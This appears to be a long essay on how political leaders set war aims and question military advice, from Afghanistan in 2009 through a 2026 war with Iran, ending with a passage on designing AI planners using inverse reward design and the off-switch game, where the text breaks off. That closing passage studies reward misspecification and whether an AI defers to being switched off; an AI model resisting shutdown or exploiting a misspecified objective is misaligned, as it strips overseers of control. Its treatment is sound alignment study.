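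General McChrystal took command in June. He proposed a larger counterinsurgency campaign, with about 40,000 additional troops. By Bob Woodward's account, McChrystal's slides at a White House meeting in October described the mission as defeating the Taliban, which surprised several of Obama's advisers. He had taken that mission from the administration's own written instructions. McChrystal, who had told his staff to follow Huntington's model, planned to achieve the aim he had been given.

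That autumn the military gave Obama three options: a hybrid with 20,000 troops that relied more on counterterrorism, a counterinsurgency with 40,000, and a more ambitious counterinsurgency with 85,000. Everyone understood that 85,000 was politically impossible, and the uniformed leaders promptly backed 40,000. Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman, and General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces across the Middle East, arranged a war game to compare the two smaller options. Other military advisers urged the White House staff to boycott it because they thought the result was predetermined. Obama told the chiefs, "I have one option that was framed as three options."

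Obama's complaint was slightly unfair, because the 20,000-troop option was a different strategy as well as a smaller force. But he could hardly choose it freely when his senior officers opposed it. Glaser and Mueller point out that rejecting military advice can be politically damaging, and cite Vali Nasr, then an adviser at the State Department, who said the White House always feared that Obama would look "soft". Obama felt that the generals were trying to limit him to a specific number of troops.

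The generals had grievances too. They had been fighting for eight years and had to wait months for a decision while soldiers were dying. When officials questioned a late request for 4,500 "enablers", the support troops a deployment needs, Defense Secretary Robert Gates came closer to resigning than on any other day in office. Sheppard and Groves (2015) blame both the military and Presidents Bush and Obama for such tensions, and think the presidents should have paid more attention to military culture.

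Gates proposed a compromise of 30,000 troops plus the enablers, with 10 percent flexibility. Obama worked out that the total would probably exceed 36,000 and complained that the military was "really cooking the thing in the direction they wanted". He authorised 30,000 and spent a day dictating a five-page order so that nobody could reinterpret it.

The review did lower the aim. In December Obama announced that the United States would reverse the Taliban's momentum and prevent it from overthrowing the government, rather than defeat it. This is some of the best evidence so far that leaders revise an aim when they see what it would take. But the revision was partly an accident, because the advisers might not have noticed how much they had asked for if McChrystal's slide had used a vaguer verb.

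A clearer aim did not produce a good result. Warden (2013), in *Was Obama’s 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, credits Obama with considering several options judiciously, but finds the strategic logic of the chosen plan questionable. According to Malkasian, more than 1,500 American military personnel were killed and over 15,000 wounded between 2009 and 2012, more casualties than in all the other years of the war up to then. At its height the war cost about $110 billion a year. The threat from al-Qaeda fell after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, but Malkasian judges that the surge was not worth it, and Obama came to see the effort as unsustainable. We can't know whether a review with better options would have avoided this, since Obama might still have chosen the surge.

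The damage to trust is easier to trace. The Strategy Bridge says that assertions about withheld options affected relations for years. A former White House official quoted in The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* described how suspicion can reinforce itself. A planner who believes a mission needs 50,000 troops, but expects the White House to halve every number, will ask for 100,000. Obama's 30,000 was halfway between the two smaller options. That doesn't prove that anyone had padded the request, but it gave later planners a reason to do so.

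### Should a general offer one recommendation?

Senior American officers often say that their job is to provide "best military advice". In Feaver and Kohn's charitable reading, the phrase means honest professional judgement backed by good staff work, whatever the boss hopes to hear. Civilians may instead hear a threat, because "best" implies that only one answer is acceptable. If the president rejects that answer and it leaks, his critics can use it against him. The word also fits badly when distinguished officers disagree, as they did in 2006 over the surge in Iraq.

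James Golby, an Army officer and political scientist, and Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official, made the fullest case against the term "best military advice" in *Why "Best Military Advice" is Bad for the Military—and Worse for Civilians* (2018). They call the term problematic for both the military and civilians, though they think its growing popularity deserves an explanation. According to the Niskanen Center's summary, they object that it is poorly defined and has no basis in statute, military doctrine or professional norms. The point about doctrine seems too strong, because the 2017 manual says that planning gives the president options "based on best military advice". But the plural "options" supports Golby and Karlin against any officer who uses the phrase to defend a single option.

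Golby had already noted in his Strategy Bridge essay that the law requires only "military advice", and that intelligence agencies label their judgements as high, medium or low confidence. Velden's general could do the same, and the cabinet would learn more from those labels than from hearing his advice called "best". He might be very sure that taking the dam would cause about 800 casualties, and much less sure that a year of bombing would bring Karst to sign a treaty.

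The Air University essay *Best Military Advice* keeps the term but proposes changing the practice. It criticises the military for recommending a detailed course of action "that does not tolerate alternative means" or adjust to political changes, and calls for a more tolerant set of alternatives.

There is still a good case for a single clear recommendation. Kennedy wanted one unfiltered military voice after the Bay of Pigs. Recommending one option makes a general commit himself. If he instead hands over five without preferring any, he has avoided the hardest part of his job, and he can say that the president picked the option if it fails. A staff that concentrates on one plan can also test it properly, whereas a rough option may turn out to need ships that are on the other side of the world. Officers also have reason to fear rough options, because once a newspaper reports that a general mentioned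 one, politicians may claim that the military has endorsed it.

Most of these points are reasons to give a recommendation, not to withhold the alternatives. Velden's general can describe all his courses and then say that he would take the dam. Feaver and Kohn add that a president has a right to hear a workable version of the course he prefers, even if the general thinks it unwise, because the president may need to see the details to understand why it is difficult.

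The worry about untested options is harder to answer. Davidson and colleagues propose two rounds of planning. Staffs would first sketch several options with different outcomes, giving rough figures for forces, costs and risks. They would plan in detail once the president had a clearer idea of what he wanted. Davidson and colleagues admit that officers will resist unless the rough options are reliable enough. If Velden's cabinet chooses the dam because staff first estimate 800 casualties, and detailed planning raises the estimate to 2,000, the cabinet has chosen its aim on a bad number. Ministers must therefore be able to reconsider their aim in the second round, but they may be reluctant to do so if they have already announced it.

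### What planning software needs as input

Suppose Velden's cabinet buys a planning program that will not run until somebody fills in a box marked "end state". Its builders adopted the normal theory when they made that box compulsory. Ministers who don't yet know whether the twenty villages matter to them have to guess or not use the program.

The ministers could run the program several times, entering a different aim each time. This would help a good deal, especially if the program generated courses of action in minutes where a staff had needed weeks. But the ministers would have to think of every aim themselves. They found the option of keeping sixteen villages only because one minister had asked the general about casualties, and nothing in an instruction to retake the whole valley would lead a program to generate that option.

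Builders could instead let the program accept a draft aim and return a few courses of action with different end states, including some the ministers had not requested. The program would then do the first round of planning that Davidson and colleagues want from military staffs. The cabinet would also have to ask how the program chose those options, for the same reason that Obama asked about his three.

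## Later wars as tests, from Vietnam to Iran in 2026

Cohen studied four exceptional leaders, all of whom won. The main objection to his argument is that a study of winners can't show whether questioning generals helps ordinary politicians. Suppose 40 leaders go to war and 20 of them question their generals closely. If ten leaders in each group win, the questioning made no difference. But a historian who studies only the ten who questioned and won will find that every winner in the study questioned their generals closely. Even if the questioners won more often, talent might explain it, because a leader with Lincoln's judgement would ask better questions and also make better use of the answers.

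Cohen's book contains a partial reply. According to Claremont Review of Books, it also has negative examples, in which American leaders mishandled Vietnam and the Persian Gulf by behaving unlike his four. He also grants that all four made mistakes and says their genius lay in their ability to tolerate disagreement, according to SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of student notes on the book. Even a minister without Churchill's other talents can perhaps learn to put up with a general who contradicts him.

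The negative examples still leave out leaders who questioned their generals and lost, and leaders who left their generals alone and did tolerably well. Jefferson Davis, a West Point graduate and former secretary of war, was closely involved in Confederate strategy and lost. James Madison, according to FindLaw's review of *Supreme Command*, left the daily conduct of the War of 1812 to his generals and admirals, and that war ended roughly in a draw.

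To answer the objection, a researcher would need to study many wars under unremarkable leaders. She would record from minutes and letters how each leader questioned officers, ideally without knowing who won, and then compare leaders who had similar forces and faced similar enemies. A leader who changed how he questioned officers mid-war would be an even better test. Four later American wars can't replace such a study, but they include ordinary leaders and bad results, and in one of them a president changed how he questioned officers.

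### Vietnam

President Johnson and a few advisers reviewed and chose bombing targets in North Vietnam at Tuesday lunches, which until late 1967 usually included no military officer. Believers in the normal theory remember these lunches. But most of the Americans who died in the war died in the south, where Cohen told PBS NewsHour that General Westmoreland had a free hand. Cohen said civilians controlled the air war over the north much more tightly than the war in the south.

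Westmoreland's strategy in Vietnam was attrition: killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. In 1967 analysts in the defense secretary's office concluded that the Americans mostly couldn't control how fast the enemy lost men, because the enemy started most of the fights and could avoid them when its losses rose too high. Westmoreland kept his command until the middle of 1968.

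Johnson did question the Joint Chiefs. According to notes of their meeting on 22 July 1965, he asked whether North Vietnam would match 100,000 more Americans with as many men of its own. The question was about as good as any of Lincoln's, but within a week he announced a large increase in troops anyway. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, argued in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that the chiefs never told Johnson plainly what they thought the war would take, and that Johnson preferred advisers who didn't press him. Ricks, a journalist who has written a history of American generals, puts more of the blame on the officers, whose quality he thinks had declined greatly since George Marshall picked the commanders of the Second World War.

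So Johnson dictated details in the air war but came close to following the normal theory in the ground war. Admirers of the normal theory blame the defeat on his interference in the air war, while Cohen blames it largely on his lack of control over the ground war. Both explanations may give too much weight to the relationship between president and generals. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* explains Johnson's decisions of July 1965 mainly by his passion for his domestic programme. If that is right, he had a reason to avoid an open argument about what the war would require, whatever his generals thought. Even a much better strategy might also have failed because of North Vietnam's determination and the weakness of the government in Saigon.

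### The Gulf War of 1991

Civilians intervened more in the Gulf War than its admirers remember, and not only in the hunt for missile launchers. In October 1990 officers showed the White House a plan to attack almost straight into the Iraqi defences. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney disliked it and had his own staff sketch an attack through the western desert. This civilian probing of an operational plan produced a better final plan, which used roughly twice as many troops and sent the main force around the western end of the Iraqi line.

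The UN Security Council had authorised force to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and President George H. W. Bush kept to that aim. On 27 February he and his advisers, including General Powell, agreed to stop after 100 hours of ground fighting.

They gave much less thought to the terms. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, largely drafted them, and Washington approved them. When he met Iraqi generals at Safwan on 3 March, they asked to fly their helicopters, because bombing had wrecked the roads and bridges. Schwarzkopf agreed to let them fly even armed helicopters. The Iraqi government then used helicopters against Shia and Kurdish rebels, weeks after Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to remove Saddam Hussein. Schwarzkopf later said the Iraqis had tricked him. Under Huntington's rule he should have stood aside once he saw a political implication, but the request looked to him like a question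 about transport.

People who credit the victory to civilian restraint must therefore account for Cheney's part in the plan, as well as the open desert, the weak opponent, the broad coalition and an aim limited enough to achieve. Cohen objects to how the war ended, but Saddam might well have survived better terms. A diplomat at Safwan might have kept the helicopters on the ground, but Iraq still had tanks and artillery, and Bush did not want to occupy the country or see it break up.

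### Iraq in 2003

George W. Bush had Cohen's *Supreme Command* with him in Texas about six months before he invaded Iraq. History News Network's *The Iraq War* says he should have followed the book's advice. Cohen favoured the invasion but later wrote, in a passage quoted in a review of *Supreme Command*, that the book didn't argue for any particular policy.

Rumsfeld did question the existing plan for a war with Iraq, which called for around 400,000 troops. He thought it slow and old-fashioned, and he pressed General Tommy Franks to revise it repeatedly until the force was far smaller. The United States invaded in March 2003 with roughly 150,000 troops and took Baghdad in three weeks. If the war had ended there, it would look like a success for civilian probing.

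On 25 February, before the invasion, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many soldiers the occupation would need. Shinseki estimated "several hundred thousand". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told Congress that the figure was wildly off the mark and that he found it hard to imagine needing more troops to keep order after the war than to win it. But an occupying army has to police towns that an invading army can go around. Wolfowitz was making an assumption about the plan that needed the kind of questioning Rumsfeld had given the old troop figure.

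This was only half of an unequal dialogue, because Rumsfeld questioned the officers' assumptions but gave them little chance to question his. Critics attribute the looting and insurgency that followed to the shortage of troops. In 2006 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Senate that Shinseki had been right that more were needed.

The American occupation authority did further damage in May 2003 when it dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs, which left many armed men without an income. The Army would also have struggled to keep several hundred thousand soldiers in Iraq for years. And no argument about troop numbers would have corrected the error in the aim itself, since Bush had gone to war largely to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. The inspectors' failure to find them led him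 to put more weight on building a democracy, and no general had first estimated what that aim would require.

### The surge of 2007

By late 2006 Bush was asking harder questions, and a review prompted by Hadley's questions led him to send five more brigades in what became known as the surge. In *The Right to Be Right* (2011), Feaver, who had worked on Bush's National Security Council staff during the review, compared the decision with the advice of two camps. One camp thinks the main danger in wartime is that civilians will ignore or micromanage the military. If Bush had followed its advice, there would have been no surge, because his senior commanders opposed one. The other camp thinks civilians must impose their strategy even when officers disagree. Feaver thought that following this camp's advice to the letter might have provoked a revolt by the generals and destroyed the surge's political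 support.

Bush took a middle course. He overrode his commanders' preference, but he spent weeks winning the chiefs' support and agreed to enlarge the Army and the Marine Corps, which partly addressed their worry about overstraining the force. Feaver had helped with the review he was praising, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, his account fits Cohen's model fairly well, since Cohen also expects leaders to persuade more often than they command.

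Monthly American military deaths in Iraq fell from more than 120 in May 2007 to fewer than 30 in December, but the surge was not the only possible cause. Sunni tribes had begun to turn against al-Qaeda in 2006, before the new brigades arrived, and the Shia leader Muqtada al-Sadr ordered his militia to stop fighting in August 2007. In parts of Baghdad, the killing may also have slowed because one sect had already driven the other out. Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tested these explanations in *Testing the Surge* (2012) and concluded that neither the tribes' revolt nor the surge would have worked without the other. Earlier tribal revolts had failed when American troops could not protect the tribes.

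Comparing Bush in 2003 with Bush in 2006 is close to a test that could answer the objection to Cohen, because the leader and the country stayed the same while the questioning improved. But by 2007 Bush also had a different defense secretary, a different commander and new Iraqi allies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The advice before the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a New York Times account that relies on anonymous interviews and was reprinted in the Irish Times, describes how President Trump decided to attack. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued in the White House that a joint attack could bring down the Islamic Republic. American analysts assessed his proposal overnight in four parts: killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei; crippling the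 country's ability to threaten its neighbours; a popular uprising; and a new secular government. They judged the first two achievable and the last two unrealistic. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem", and his decision did not depend on it.

This exchange is good evidence that examining a plan can change an aim. Trump heard an ambitious aim, learned that force was unlikely to achieve it, and set it aside as a reason for war.

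The warnings about consequences had less effect. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Trump that a long campaign would drastically deplete American weapons stocks, including missile interceptors. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, he also said in several briefings that Iran could use mines, drones and missiles to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed. Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably capitulate first, and that the military could deal with the strait if it didn't. Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran* reports another warning, about casualties and regional instability, at a meeting on 18 February, after which the debate moved towards a larger strike. Linn (2026), in *Trump received a warning on Iran fallout*, adds that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national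 intelligence, and senior commanders predicted heavy casualties.

Caine described options and risks but would not say whether Trump should go to war. KRDO reported that his supporters saw this as his job, since a general should not dictate policy. His approach avoided everything that critics of "best military advice" dislike, but it had a drawback they may have underrated. He might warn that one part of the operation would be difficult, then mention that the United States had a nearly unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. He meant these as separate facts, but Trump seemed to think the second cancelled out the first. When newspapers reported Caine's concerns, Trump wrote that it was "100% incorrect" to say the general opposed the war. CFR pointed out that the reports had described concern about the risks.

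At the last meeting, on 26 February, Trump asked everyone for their views. Vice President JD Vance called the war a bad idea but promised to support it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they shouldn't attack if the goal was regime change or an uprising, but that they could destroy Iran's missile programme. Caine again laid out the risks without giving an opinion. The treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage an oil shock, were absent because Trump had kept the group small to prevent leaks. He approved the attack the next afternoon.

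One can read these meetings as a dialogue that worked badly, or as one that worked and led to a decision its critics dislike. Trump heard the main objections, and people familiar with the discussions said, in a report carried by To Vima, that he and his advisers had considered how to force the strait open. But there is little sign in the record that he followed up on the answer he was given, for example by asking how long it would take to reopen the strait if Iran closed it, and with how many interceptors left. A firm recommendation from Caine might have prompted such questions, or it might have changed nothing, since Vance opposed the war to Trump's face and Trump went ahead.

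### What the administration said it was fighting for

After the first strikes killed Khamenei, Trump called on Iranians to rise up. *Bombing Iran, Trump has 'epic fury' but endgame undefined* (Tandon, 2026) reported two days later that Trump had already denied the war was about regime change. *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, 2026) collected his later statements, which supply most of the table's rows up to August.

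| Date in 2026 | Stated aim, or condition for ending the war | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Iranians should take over their government | Regime change appears to be an aim |
| 2 March | Destroy Iran's missiles and navy, deny it a nuclear weapon, end its support for armed groups abroad | Regime change is not on the list |
| 7 April | The military objectives are met; Iran must reopen the strait | The strait becomes a condition |
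| 17 June | A signed memorandum: an end to hostilities, an open strait, 60 days of nuclear talks | Negotiation takes over from force |
| 8 July | Dealing with Iran is "over" | Trump abandons the memorandum |
| 24 July | Either keep fighting or make a deal | A deal becomes possible again |
| 19 August | Economic warfare and isolation | The main means changes |
| 4 December | The blockade is working, so neither a deal nor new strikes are needed | A deal is no longer necessary |

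The administration denied that its aims kept changing. The White House's *Operation Epic Fury* says they have been "unchanged, unambiguous, and consistent" since the operation began, and cites officials' statements from 2 to 10 March as evidence. At the end of March, a White House official repeated the same four goals to Axios for *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* and said the military was meeting or surpassing its benchmarks on all of them.

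The claim is partly true. Nearly every official who gave a list included the missiles, and most included the navy, but the lists differed. On 2 March Vance named preventing a nuclear bomb as the primary objective, while Rubio spoke of short-range missiles and the navy. Two days later Caine listed the missiles, the navy and Iran's capacity to rebuild, but left out nuclear weapons and support for armed groups. A general might reasonably mention only the military part, so these differences don't prove that anyone had changed the aim.

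But missiles and ships are military targets. The administration was more consistent about what it would destroy than about the political condition the destruction should bring about. Its collection also starts on 2 March, so it leaves out the call for an uprising two days before, and it can't cover what came later. ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) points out that reopening the strait was not an original objective, because the strait was open when the war began.

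Scribner notes that denying Iran a nuclear weapon is the one political aim Trump has never dropped. Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* describes a retreat even on this aim, from eliminating Iran's nuclear capability to securing an agreement that would constrain it. In August Iran still had about 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, which officials believed was buried under sites bombed in 2025.

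### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. The coalition struck a little over 150 in the first 24 hours of the Gulf War, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. Experts cited by RTÉ said the opening assault on Iran was about twice the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or more than 340 a day. They included over 2,000 command posts and related targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

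Much of this speed came from the Maven Smart System, software that the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and people are supposed to check them. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike each target, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. CSIS estimates that the first day's total was ten times what had been possible without the system. In earlier exercises, an Army corps using it needed about 20 people to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

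A girls' school in the city of Minab was among the places hit on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders can't tell how much the software contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

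Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems help commanders strike as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether more and faster strikes lead to success. After 29 days, the Pentagon could report more than 11,000 targets struck, but the strait was still mostly closed and Iran's government was still in place. The target count rose every day whether or not the political situation improved, so it was easy to mistake for progress.

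### Did the aims change through dialogue?

The best-documented case of military advice changing Trump's mind during the war concerns the means of fighting it. In mid-July he met his advisers to discuss much wider attacks, according to Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the regional commander, then recommended stopping the two-week bombing campaign around the strait. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that he believed the strikes had weakened Iran's ability to attack ships, but that the designated targets there were mostly gone and there was no point in continuing unless Trump returned to major combat. Caine warned privately that interceptors were running short. Trump had been leaning towards escalation, but he paused the strikes on 24 July.

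Officers told Trump that his method had reached its limit, and he listened, as Cohen would hope. The pause didn't last. Trump announced another round of strikes on 2 August, but by the end of that month he had shifted mainly to economic pressure. Caine had meanwhile become more outspoken about the dangers of escalation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Washington is 'Looking for an Off-Ramp' from Iran War*, though he still told Trump that the military could inflict massive damage if ordered to.

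The aims mostly changed in other ways. Reopening the strait became an aim because Iran closed it. The June memorandum came out of bargaining with Iran and collapsed within weeks, after Iranian attacks on shipping and American retaliation. Only the February decision not to fight for regime change clearly followed from advisers examining a proposal, and Trump blurred even that on the first day of the war by urging Iranians to take over their government.

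Just Security's essay on Clausewitz attributes much of the failure to these shifts, and argues that leaders must state the political condition they want before operational planning starts. This is close to the sequence in the normal theory, and it seems too strict. Trump was better informed on 12 February, after his analysts had examined Netanyahu's proposal piece by piece, than he would have been if he had fixed his aim the day before. It is sensible for a government to drop an aim because it has learned what achieving it would take. A government goes wrong when it takes on new aims, whether in speeches or because the enemy forces them on it, without reassessing what they would require. Air Force doctrine, quoted in Just Security's essay on airpower, also allows objectives to change with the situation.

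The war fits neither model well. Caine behaved much like Huntington's officer, advising on military matters and leaving policy to the president. But Trump reviewed strike plans day by day, which the civilian in the normal theory would not do. He had the access Cohen wants leaders to have, but before the war he seems to have used it more to hear how the attack would go than to probe what would follow it.

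CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait, and tankers were still coming under attack. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. It had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Trump argued that the blockade made both a deal and new American strikes unnecessary, though he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its own strikes.

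Better deliberation might not have prevented this stalemate, although critics blame poor deliberation for it. After Khamenei was killed on the first night, Iran's leaders knew their own survival was at stake, which gave them a reason to endure almost anything. Aircraft can't hold a coastline or determine how much uranium is buried, and Iran needs only a few drones and mines to deter shipping. Trump had also just seen quick successes in the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president in January, and these may have persuaded him more than any briefing could. The better argument for blaming the deliberation is that, before the bombing began, Caine had described the two problems that hurt the United States most, the strait and the shortage of interceptors.

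## Two designs for an AI planner: a fixed objective or a learned one

Before the war with Iran, General Caine warned Trump about the Strait of Hormuz and the supply of interceptors, but the aims the administration first announced mentioned neither. An AI planner will raise such matters only if its design gives them some weight. A planner with a fixed objective, which corresponds to the normal theory, gives weight only to what the stated aim covers. A planner that learns its objective, treating the stated aim as evidence of it, comes closer to the unequal dialogue. But this design usually assumes that the leader already knows what he wants, which a dialogue doesn't require.

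### Planning for a fixed objective

A fixed-objective planner predicts the results of each possible plan, scores them against the stated aim, and returns the plan with the highest expected score. If p stands for a plan and S for the score, it looks for

*the p that maximises E[S(results of p)]*

where E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Such a planner can predict battles very well and still give no weight to anything that S leaves out.

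Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a system of this kind for South Korea's armed forces or any others with similar doctrine. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the tasks, purpose, constraints and end state. Other models map the terrain and estimate where unseen enemy units are. The system then generates several courses of action, tests each one in a simulated war game against the enemy's most likely course, and recommends the one with the best prospects, taking account of expected damage and reliability. It continually updates its picture of the enemy but has no similar step for checking whether headquarters set the right objective.

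A fixed objective is reasonable for a battalion that has to take a hill, because its aim comes from above. Park and colleagues leave strategy out of their design because it also involves diplomacy and politics. The danger is that someone later uses the same architecture for cabinet decisions, with a sentence from a minister as the objective instead of an order from headquarters.

A fixed objective has advantages. Ministers can read the aim, test the planner on old cases, and know that its ranking changes only when the facts or the aim change. It is also clear who chose the aim. But the planner is more rigid than Huntington's officer, who was supposed to alter his military solution after hearing political advice. The planner's ranking will reflect such advice only if somebody rewrites the objective.

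### Why not write a better aim?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, with a contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world, which real contracts almost never do.

Most of the reasons apply to a cabinet. Velden's ministers can't foresee every situation, and they don't have time to think through even the ones they can. They may care about things they can't measure, such as whether the villagers will accept their government afterwards. They may also leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more next month, which economists call planned renegotiation. American civilians do much the same when they put off defining an end state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors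 in specifying rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right behaviour for every possible input and output.

People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. She walks around it, though her contract never mentioned vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A longer list of rules would not fully solve this, because sometimes breaking the vase is right, such as when the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need a way to consult the norms around them, as the worker does.

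Adding terms to an objective because they are easy to measure can make it worse. Schools that pay teachers by test scores get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't measure, so economists sometimes recommend a weaker incentive on the measurable task. A planner scored partly on the number of targets destroyed would likewise favor destroying targets over aims that are harder to measure.

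### A game with a hidden goal

The formal alternative comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a person and a machine:

*M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩*

S is the set of possible states of the world. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state after they act. Θ is the set of things the person might want, and θ is the one she does want. R is the reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ. P₀ gives the starting probabilities, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Both players try to maximise the same sum:

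*E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]*

Only the person observes θ. The machine starts with a probability for each candidate and updates it whenever she does something:

*new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability that someone who wants θ would do this*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Unlike the officer in Feaver's monitoring game, who has his own preferences, the machine here has no separate interest and goes wrong only when it lacks information about θ.

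In Velden, a minister's question can be evidence of what she values, just as an order can. When she asks why the offensive would cause 6,000 casualties, the planner should raise the probability that casualties matter to her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the size of such an update depends on the person's whole strategy, not just on the action the machine observed. If the minister queries every figure, her question about casualties is only weak evidence that they matter to her.

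The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she thought only about her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this at face value would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that recognises the hint will make 50 of each, worth 50. Ministers are in her position, and may do better by explaining what they care about than by issuing the order they would give if nobody had to interpret it.

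### Treating the stated aim as evidence

Writing down an aim is a human action, so the written aim can also be evidence of what the person wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that scores dirt higher than grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she hadn't considered, and may drive into it if it takes her reward literally.

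Their method asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write what she wrote, given the situations she had in mind. Let v be the weights she wrote and w a candidate for the weights she really holds. Then

*P(w | v) ∝ [exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)] × P(w)*

Here φ(v) describes the behaviour that v produces in the situations Alice expected, and w·φ(v) is how good that behaviour is if w is the true reward. β measures her skill at writing rewards. Z(w) adjusts for how well the other rewards she could have written would have done, and P(w) is the prior probability of w. None of the situations she expected contained lava, so she was equally likely to write v whether the true reward penalises lava or ignores it, and her silence about lava does not change the relative odds of the two.

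The robot can then plan cautiously by choosing the course whose worst case is best:

*the p that maximises the lowest value of w·φ(p) among the plausible w*

In a simulated grid world, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Both kinds did worse when the software first classified each square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robots had to reason from these labels, which made it harder to judge how uncertain they should be. A planner may likewise fail to be cautious about escalation if its model classifies every foreign reaction as something harmless before it reasons about what ministers want.

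Worst-case planning can also be too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot using it will avoid unfamiliar good things along with bad ones, and they expected that asking the designer questions would be a better use of the uncertainty. The method also needs a reference point for judging the worst case. If that reference point is staying put, a very uncertain robot will stay put, which may be fine in a grid world but would leave Velden's capital without water.

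### What the planner should do about escalation

Now suppose Karst has a powerful ally that might enter the war if Velden retakes the whole valley. The cabinet's instruction, "restore the capital's water and keep it safe", doesn't cover this risk. A limited offensive to take the dam is worth 60 to the cabinet. The full offensive is worth 100 if the cabinet cares little about escalation and −100 if it cares a lot. Nothing the ministers have said makes either attitude more likely, so the odds are equal.

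The fixed-objective planner scores only the water supply, so it chooses the full offensive, which protects the pipeline better. The offensive's true expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0.

A planner that considers both possibilities compares 0 with 60 and chooses the limited offensive. It would make the same choice if it considered only the worst case.

A third planner asks the ministers how much they care about escalation. Preparing and answering the question takes time worth 5. If they care little, the planner recommends the full offensive, and if they care a lot, it recommends the limited one. The expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 − 5, or 75.

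| Planner | Cabinet cares little | Cabinet cares a lot | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed objective | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Cautious | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Asks first | 95 | 55 | 75 |

The ranking does not depend much on the equal odds. With these payoffs, asking is best whenever the chance that the cabinet cares a lot lies between about 3 and 87 percent. But the example favors the learned objective, because the fixed one's only fault is that it omits escalation. If the ministers had included escalation with the right weight, the same planner would have averaged 80 and avoided the loss from asking. So the case for a learned objective depends on how often leaders leave out something important, and the wars since 1861 suggest that they often do.

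### When deferring to the leader scores higher

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a closely related choice. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. U is the action's value to the human, compared with 0 for switching off. If π(U) is the probability that she lets the action proceed, the advantage of waiting is

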